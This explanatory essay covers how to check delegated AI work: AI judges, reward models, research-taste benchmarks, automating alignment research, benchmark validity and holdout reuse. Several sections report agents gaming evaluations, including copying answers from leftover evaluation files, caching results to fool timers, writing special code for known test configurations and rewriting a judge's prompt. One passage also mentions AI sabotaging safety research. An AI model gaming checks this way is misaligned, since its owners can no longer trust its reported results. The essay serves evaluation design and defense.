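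AI judges have problems of their own. The one that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance work nearly tripled GPT-5.5's measured success rate. *SoundnessBench* (2026) shows that a judge's strictness can depend heavily on its instructions. With a standard prompt, the older model LLaMA-3.3-70B approved every research proposal that experts considered sound, but also 94.6% of the weak ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it approved 74.4% of the sound proposals and 44.4% of the weak ones. If half of all proposals were sound, the share of sound ones among those it approved would rise from 51% to 63%, so more than a third of the approved proposals would still be weak.

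Adding a second judge may not help much. Two judges that each miss 20% of faults will together miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same faults. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems checking each other are likely to share blind spots and so create false confidence.

People can also teach a goal without describing it, by comparing examples, which is how reward models usually learn. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends on the difference between the scores:

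$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's probability to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the comparisons people made.

Christiano and colleagues used this method in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without anyone writing a formula for a good one. It took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. In another task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Because the comparisons were based on what looked good to the people watching, the hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

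*My AI model delta compared to Christiano* raises a deeper objection. It argues that someone buying a fridge couldn't write a test that picks out the best one by her own long-term values. Even a perfect simulation of her wouldn't help, because neither what she says she wants nor what she chooses matches those values exactly. If so, no number of comparisons can recover them. But a buyer usually needs only a fridge that is good enough, and she can complain if it is noisy. The objection matters more for decisions that she can't reverse, or whose faults she would never notice.

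### Can AI judge research ideas?

Choosing a research project combines several of these difficulties, since results come late, a proper trial is expensive, and experts disagree. Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test how well models make such choices in AI safety research. They collected 93 proposals written by people and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have prompted them. They added some questions of their own, then had the model write new proposals in response. Experienced researchers scored these from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores.

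Before discussion, researchers agreed on about 53% of comparisons, when chance alone would give 50%. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only preferences held with strong confidence. Some of the original disagreement arose because somebody had misread a proposal, which a conversation can easily fix. Researchers also disagreed about how well a technique would work, and it may take an experiment to settle that.

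Even with an agreement rate of 53%, developers can learn what most experts prefer if they collect enough comparisons. If every comparison were equally contested, that rate would mean that each researcher picked the more popular proposal about 62% of the time. A majority of 25 such researchers would then pick it about nine times in ten. Most experts could still be wrong, though. Astronomers could settle Pluto's status by vote because they were choosing a definition, but whether a research idea works doesn't depend on how many experts prefer it.

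For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strong preferences with a gap of at least two points between the proposals, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that human researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time, though this estimate sometimes combines scores from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

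Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate model, at 60%. It reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing such pairs give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question, which better instructions might correct.

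Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best agents of the time. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models and found two near chance and one below it. With 92 pairs, the standard error for guessing is about five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. A reader of Baig and colleagues' post also objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. But the newest models did not do noticeably better than the older ones, as they should have if skill at checkable tasks automatically improved research judgement.

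*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead judged research proposals by how well they matched what human communities went on to study. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, from machine learning systems to automated research. The models fell well short, though they matched the general directions better than the concrete approaches people took within them. This standard measures conformity as well as taste, since a model whose ideas were better than the community's would also score badly. Two of the models could not have seen any of the reference papers during training, so they could not have relied on memory.

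### Safety research as the contested case

Whether people can delegate such research matters most in AI safety, because they may need a lot of it quickly. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that safety work may not be finished in time if AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human researchers. He therefore wants to build AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts, which he thinks is easier than building a safe superintelligence directly.

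Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate them. "Number-go-up" work has a clear score to raise. In normal science, researchers make predictions, run experiments and criticise each other's methods. In conceptual research, such as working out what would count as evidence that a far more capable AI is safe, people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. He is fairly optimistic about much of alignment research because it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is more worried about the conceptual part.

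An AI system's alignment research may be harder to judge than a colleague's, even for researchers who could eventually solve the problem themselves and so should be able to recognise good work on it. Carlsmith notes that people don't judge their colleagues by the work alone. They usually have reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research. They may have no such evidence about an AI system, and then they have to examine its work more closely. He calls relying on such evidence process-focused evaluation and examining the work itself output-focused evaluation, and he expects people to need both.

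His plan is to automate the empirical work first. AI systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI, understand its internal workings and detect deception. Better methods would help people evaluate the conceptual research later.

Experts could barely agree on the proposals for empirical research in TASTE, which seems to count against the first step. But they were judging ideas before anyone had run the experiments, and Carlsmith's hope rests largely on what people can learn from the results. The study by Kirgis and colleagues is more worrying because human reviewers rejected both of the finished papers, although this also shows that people could still recognise poor work.

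An AI system that secretly wants power could also sabotage its safety research or hold back its best ideas, which would make its results much less trustworthy. Safety research is a young field, so there are few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Carlsmith takes some comfort that other sciences, and AI development itself, face similar evaluation problems, which gives companies strong commercial reasons to solve them. But they may solve them too late for safety research, where mistakes could do far more harm.

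Researchers have begun to test the conceptual part directly. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three benchmarks for the kind of argument people use in philosophy and in thinking about the future of AI, where no experiment can settle the answer in time to be useful. These benchmarks still face Carlsmith's problem, because somebody has to decide which arguments are good.

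### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Even if nobody can write a test for a task, a model may learn to do it by practising on other tasks. People often rely on skills carrying over in this way. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Easy To Hard Discipline Academic Careers Paths*, on Overcoming Bias, that organisations first test people on less important tasks that are easy to judge, then promote those who do well to more important tasks that are harder to judge. He thinks universities should do the same, with more scholars proving themselves in technical subjects before moving to the humanities.

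The comparison with AI is imperfect. A good junior manager is likely to become a decent senior one, partly because the jobs are similar and partly because skills tend to go together in people. An AI model can prove theorems that no mathematician can and still produce a cluttered chart. Karpathy attributes this unevenness to how models learn. They improve rapidly at tasks that a computer can check, but their progress on other tasks depends on luck in how well training generalises, or on imitating people, which is a weaker method.

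Predictions that AI's success on measurable tasks would carry over to other work have often been too optimistic. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could do anything a person can. That was three years earlier. Sanderson expected the gold medal to be just another benchmark, and Patel now thinks that was right. In July 2026, Patel asked whether there might still be many jobs AI couldn't do by the time it had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that November. In the same month, no model that Epoch AI tested on tasks from Epoch's own work met its standard for employees on any of them.

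Evidence also suggests that some skill carries over from tasks with clear measures of success to tasks without them. METR found that agents improved about as fast on messy work as on tidy work, and the best results on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly even though a computer could grade few of its projects. Training on similar work could also explain these gains, since AI companies pay experts to write examples and grading rubrics for office jobs.

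In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI had advanced so fast in fields where answers can be checked, and because of what this implied for AI research. He also cites an assessment by METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic, as evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. Once AI matches the best AI researchers, he expects automated research to produce AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030.

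This argument relies on automating AI research, which is unusually easy to score because a computer can measure how fast a program trains a model or how well the model predicts text. Automated researchers would then have to find better ways to train AI on everything else, so skill at proofs doesn't need to turn directly into skill at law or management. Patel himself rejects a simpler version of the argument. When a reader objected that he saw nothing like this in his daily work with AI, Patel answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that it was totally wrong to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all office work. He had long argued that models lack basic abilities to learn on the job.

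Others expect it to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he still expects rapid near-term progress. He thinks that by next year AI will beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both men agreed that the gap between their estimates is not huge and that even a 20% chance calls for serious planning.

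The advance in mathematics supports the first half of Patel's forecast much better than the second. AI development includes many tasks with quick and accurate scores, although the weak results on TASTE suggest that choosing what to work on may remain a bottleneck. In other fields, how much automated researchers can help depends largely on why the goals are hard to measure. They might make careful reviews cheap, or build judges that are harder to fool. But a bank that makes ten-year loans will still have to wait years to find out how many borrowers repay, however fast the researchers work.

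## How should a numerical task be set up and checked?

When a task has a usable number, its owner can do a lot to make that number trustworthy before an agent starts work. She can begin by listing everything the agent could do to raise its score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) argues that every available action that can improve the score is part of the task, even if the instructions don't mention it. If the wholesaler's agent can edit the timer, her real task is "make the program faster or edit the timer".

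Shao and colleagues call a test's protocol valid if an agent can't succeed without the ability the test is supposed to measure. In one case they constructed, a benchmark ran each program on some inputs to warm it up, then timed it on the same inputs. An agent's program stored its results during the warm-up, so the timer measured only the time taken to look them up, about 0.009 milliseconds. Programmers store results all the time, so a rule against cheating wouldn't clearly have covered this. Timing the program on different inputs would have fixed the problem.

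They also audited the records of 2,385 runs on existing benchmarks. On Frontier Science, 67% of the 494 successful runs had misleading scores, mostly because the agent had found the paper a question came from and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the source averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. Five of the audited benchmarks had no misleading scores. An AI judge classified the runs, and it missed 9 of 38 cases of copying that people had identified, so the true share on Frontier Science may be higher.

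Copying is sometimes fine for someone who is delegating. On another benchmark, an agent had to design an efficient network for sorting a list, and it wrote down the best published design. This is poor evidence that the agent can design anything, but the result would satisfy an owner who just needed the network.

### Sealing the workspace

The most basic precaution is to put the answers where the agent can't reach them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a September study of agents that mostly review contracts, describes early runs in which the agents could read files and the results of previous evaluations were still in their workspace. The agents opened the old results, found the expected answer to the current case and copied it word for word. They scored 100% on one suite of 47 contract cases, but only 68.1% (32 of 47) in a workspace with no old results and no tools. Across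 six suites, scores of 100% fell to between 35.3% and 88.9%.

The drop may slightly overstate the cheating, because the agents lost their tools as well as the answers. Some got stuck trying to call tools that no longer existed, until Wahi clearly told them not to near the top of their prompt.

A faulty answer key for one of the 47 cases exposed the cheating by accident. The key treated a full stop in a standard opening sentence as a fatal violation. No honest agent would give that answer, so a perfect score was impossible without cheating. Wahi now recommends planting such a case in every suite and investigating any perfect score. An agent could still escape detection by deliberately getting the impossible case wrong.

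Sealing the workspace is more dependable than telling agents not to cheat, which had only a weak effect in BAITBENCH. Developers can also work on the model itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) reduced reward hacking in one open model by limiting an internal signal associated with it. Someone who rents an agent usually can't do this.

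A sealed verifier can still be faulty. In another of Wahi's experiments, an AI system rewrote the instructions of an AI judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One rewrite deleted the scoring guide, after which the scoring program could not read the judge's replies and silently recorded a 3 every time. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the broken version beat the original. Only a human audit found the fault. Shao and colleagues found a benchmark that gave full credit for an empty submission. An owner can find many such faults in minutes by submitting an empty file, the unchanged program and a deliberately broken one.

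### Fresh data for the final check

Even if the agent can't read the tests, it can tailor its work to the cases it is scored on. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three AI models speed up small programs for graphics processors. The models got detailed scores on a few configurations, such as particular input sizes. Gallego then tested each winning program once on a configuration not used in the search. Of 53 programs that were at least 5% faster on the familiar configurations, 16 were wrong or not meaningfully faster on the new one.

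Nobody had asked the models to game the tests. Most of the 16 programs were highly tuned for the familiar configurations but not for others. One was 8.1 times as fast as the original on the familiar configurations but 10% slower on the new one. Two of the 16 had little room to improve on the new configuration, because it already ran about as fast as the hardware allowed.

The final check has to measure everything that matters, including speed. Nine of the 16 programs relied on special treatment of familiar configurations. Eight of those nine gave correct results on a new configuration but ran slower than the original program, so they would have passed a check that tested only correctness.

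Fresh data also has to be hard to guess. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the hidden configuration, and in each case at least one model wrote special code for it. Models can also guess a configuration that comes from a short, standard list. Some of the hidden sizes worked well because they weren't powers of two, the sizes the models had prepared for. The wholesaler can use data that nobody could know in advance by running the old and new programs on sales from the days after the agent has finished.

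### How a held-out test wears out

A held-out test becomes less reliable if people use its results to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin flip, so there was nothing to learn. Half of the examples were for training and half were held out. The researchers looked for numbers that happened to go with the label in both halves, then built a predictor from the 500 that looked best. No predictor could do better than 50% on new examples, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out half because that half had helped choose the numbers.

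*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a contestant could exploit this in a prediction contest. She submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each question. By my rough calculation, 1,000 random entries on a test with 4,000 yes-or-no questions would give her a score of about 61% without any knowledge of the subject.

Both papers propose giving out less information. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst gets only the training score, which she already knew. If they differ too much, she gets the held-out score with random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

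Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. On a test of 1,000 questions with a margin of one percentage point, changing one answer moves the score by 0.1 percentage points, so the reported score stays the same. Anthropic's agents, which discovered correct labels by changing one prediction at a time, would have learned nothing from such a change. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 entries from a real contest, the rankings barely changed, so honest contestants would have lost little.

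The Ladder gives less protection against someone with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Agents that share their scores create much the same problem.

Limiting replies works because it limits how closely the final result can fit the test data. If the agent learns about the test only through the replies, each possible series of replies leads to one final model. With $M$ possible series and $n$ test examples, the measured error rate is within

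$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give an example with 5,000 test examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. The agent learns only whether each submission is the best so far. By the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible series of replies, but the margin of error has only grown from 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points.

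In Bertran and colleagues' experiments on eight machine-learning datasets, agents that got only these yes-or-no replies did as well as agents that saw full scores, and even those that saw full scores overfit little. The amount of test data may explain why Gallego found a 30% failure rate. Bertran and colleagues had thousands of test examples for every task, while Gallego's models typically got scores on about three configurations. Gallego calculates that even ten yes-or-no replies would require about 530 configurations to guarantee a score accurate to within a tenth of the scale. An owner with only a few test cases should therefore worry much more about reusing them than an owner with thousands.

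Bertran and colleagues also gave agents direct access to the test data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on the test data was more than 10% better than on unseen data. To detect this, the researchers asked a fresh agent to rebuild each model from the training data and a description of at most 128 tokens. The rebuilt model fell short of the original score in all 38 of these cases and in only 6 of the other 64. For a single job, it may be easier to hold back some data and test the program on it once, at the end. If the program fails and the agent learns why, the next version needs to be tested on new data.

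### Several metrics and firm limits

An additional metric is useful if the agent can't raise it with the same trick that raises the first. In one of Wahi's suites, an optimiser found that the AI judge favoured explanations containing certain legal terms, and told the agent to put those terms in every answer. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at identifying faults in the documents. An owner who measured both would notice that only the acceptance rate had improved. She can combine such metrics with a geometric mean, as Anthropic's researchers did.

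A constraint is a simpler way to set a minimum standard. The wholesaler could require that the new program use no more memory than the old one and produce the same tax log. But a constraint covers only what it states. One of Gallego's tasks prohibited building configuration values into the program as constants. The winning program read the value while running, as required, but then switched to special code if it was the expected one.

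Neither approach helps if the answer key is wrong. In one system that Wahi studied, a bug marked some documents as acceptable when human reviewers had said they broke the rules. The agent lost points for correctly reporting missing tax clauses, and the optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

### What to check after a proof checker

A proof checker doesn't check whether the theorem is the intended one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, and a computer could confirm the fault in 398 of these, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These counts don't give an error rate, because many problems appear in several variants.

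One problem in the CombiBench collection included the condition that a sequence has no period shorter than $N$. The Lean version required that no number below $N$ be a period. But zero is below $N$, and every sequence repeats after zero steps, so no sequence could meet the condition. A prover could use this contradiction to "solve" the problem without doing any of the intended mathematics. Other Lean statements can be satisfied but are too easy. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) points out that provers get full credit for proving versions that leave out part of the original problem.

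Ordinary mathematical habits can also cause mistakes. In Lean's natural numbers, $2 - 3$ equals 0 and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula that looks right to a mathematician may mean something else in Lean.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements led by Google DeepMind, has corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics. Experts review each new statement, and contributors prove small facts about new definitions to check whether they behave as expected. The AI system AlphaProof also tries to prove and disprove the statements, and a surprising success often reveals a mistake. Settling the statement before anyone has a proof also helps. For example, OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations used a statement that was already in this collection, with only technical changes.

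Sometimes the original question is unclear. In January 2026, Harmonic's AI prover Aristotle proved a version of Erdős's problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the wording on the problem's website was vague, so it was at first uncertain whether Erdős had meant this version, though the problem now counts as solved.

The explanation people read may also differ from the proof the computer checked. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a draft proof by ChatGPT that contained a gap. When Aristotle wrote the Lean version, it replaced the faulty step with one that worked. The mathematicians found the gap only afterwards, and had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language to see how Aristotle had avoided it.

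### When is a human review worth the cost?

Suppose a right result is worth $10,000 to a company, and a wrong one costs it $50,000 if it is used. An expert can review a result for $1,000. She catches 90% of the wrong ones, which the company throws away, and never rejects a right one. If a share $q$ of the results are wrong, the average value of a result is

$$10{,}000(1-q) - 50{,}000q = 10{,}000 - 60{,}000q$$

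without a review, and

$$10{,}000(1-q) - 0.1 \times 50{,}000q - 1{,}000 = 9{,}000 - 15{,}000q$$

with one. If 10% of results are wrong, the review raises the average value from $4,000 to $7,500. The two values are equal when $q = 1{,}000/45{,}000$, or about 2.2%. If errors are rarer than that, the review costs more than it saves.

The relevant error rate is the share of wrong answers among results that pass the automatic tests, and it can be very high on hard tasks. In the earlier example of a hard task, a fairly accurate check accepted about 20 wrong answers for every 10 right ones. At that rate, the company would lose about $1,000 per result even with the review, so it shouldn't delegate the task.

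Real reviewers also reject good work. If the expert rejected 32% of correct results, as METR's maintainers did with patches their projects had already approved, the value with review at a 10% error rate would fall from $7,500 to $4,620. That is still slightly better than no review.

The assumption that she catches 90% of errors may be too generous for some kinds of work. One of Gallego's faulty programs contained a constant that was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion. Another ran at a third of the original speed on the new configuration, though nothing in its code obviously singled out the familiar configurations. A careful reader could easily miss both faults, but running the programs on new inputs exposed them.

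The company could save money by reviewing only a random sample, but first it needs to know that errors are rare. At the break-even error rate of 2.2%, the expert would find a fault in about 2% of results. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below break-even, the company would need her to review 149 results in a row without finding a fault, at a cost of $149,000. It would have to start again if it switched to a new model or a different kind of job. A company with only a few such jobs a year may as well review every result.
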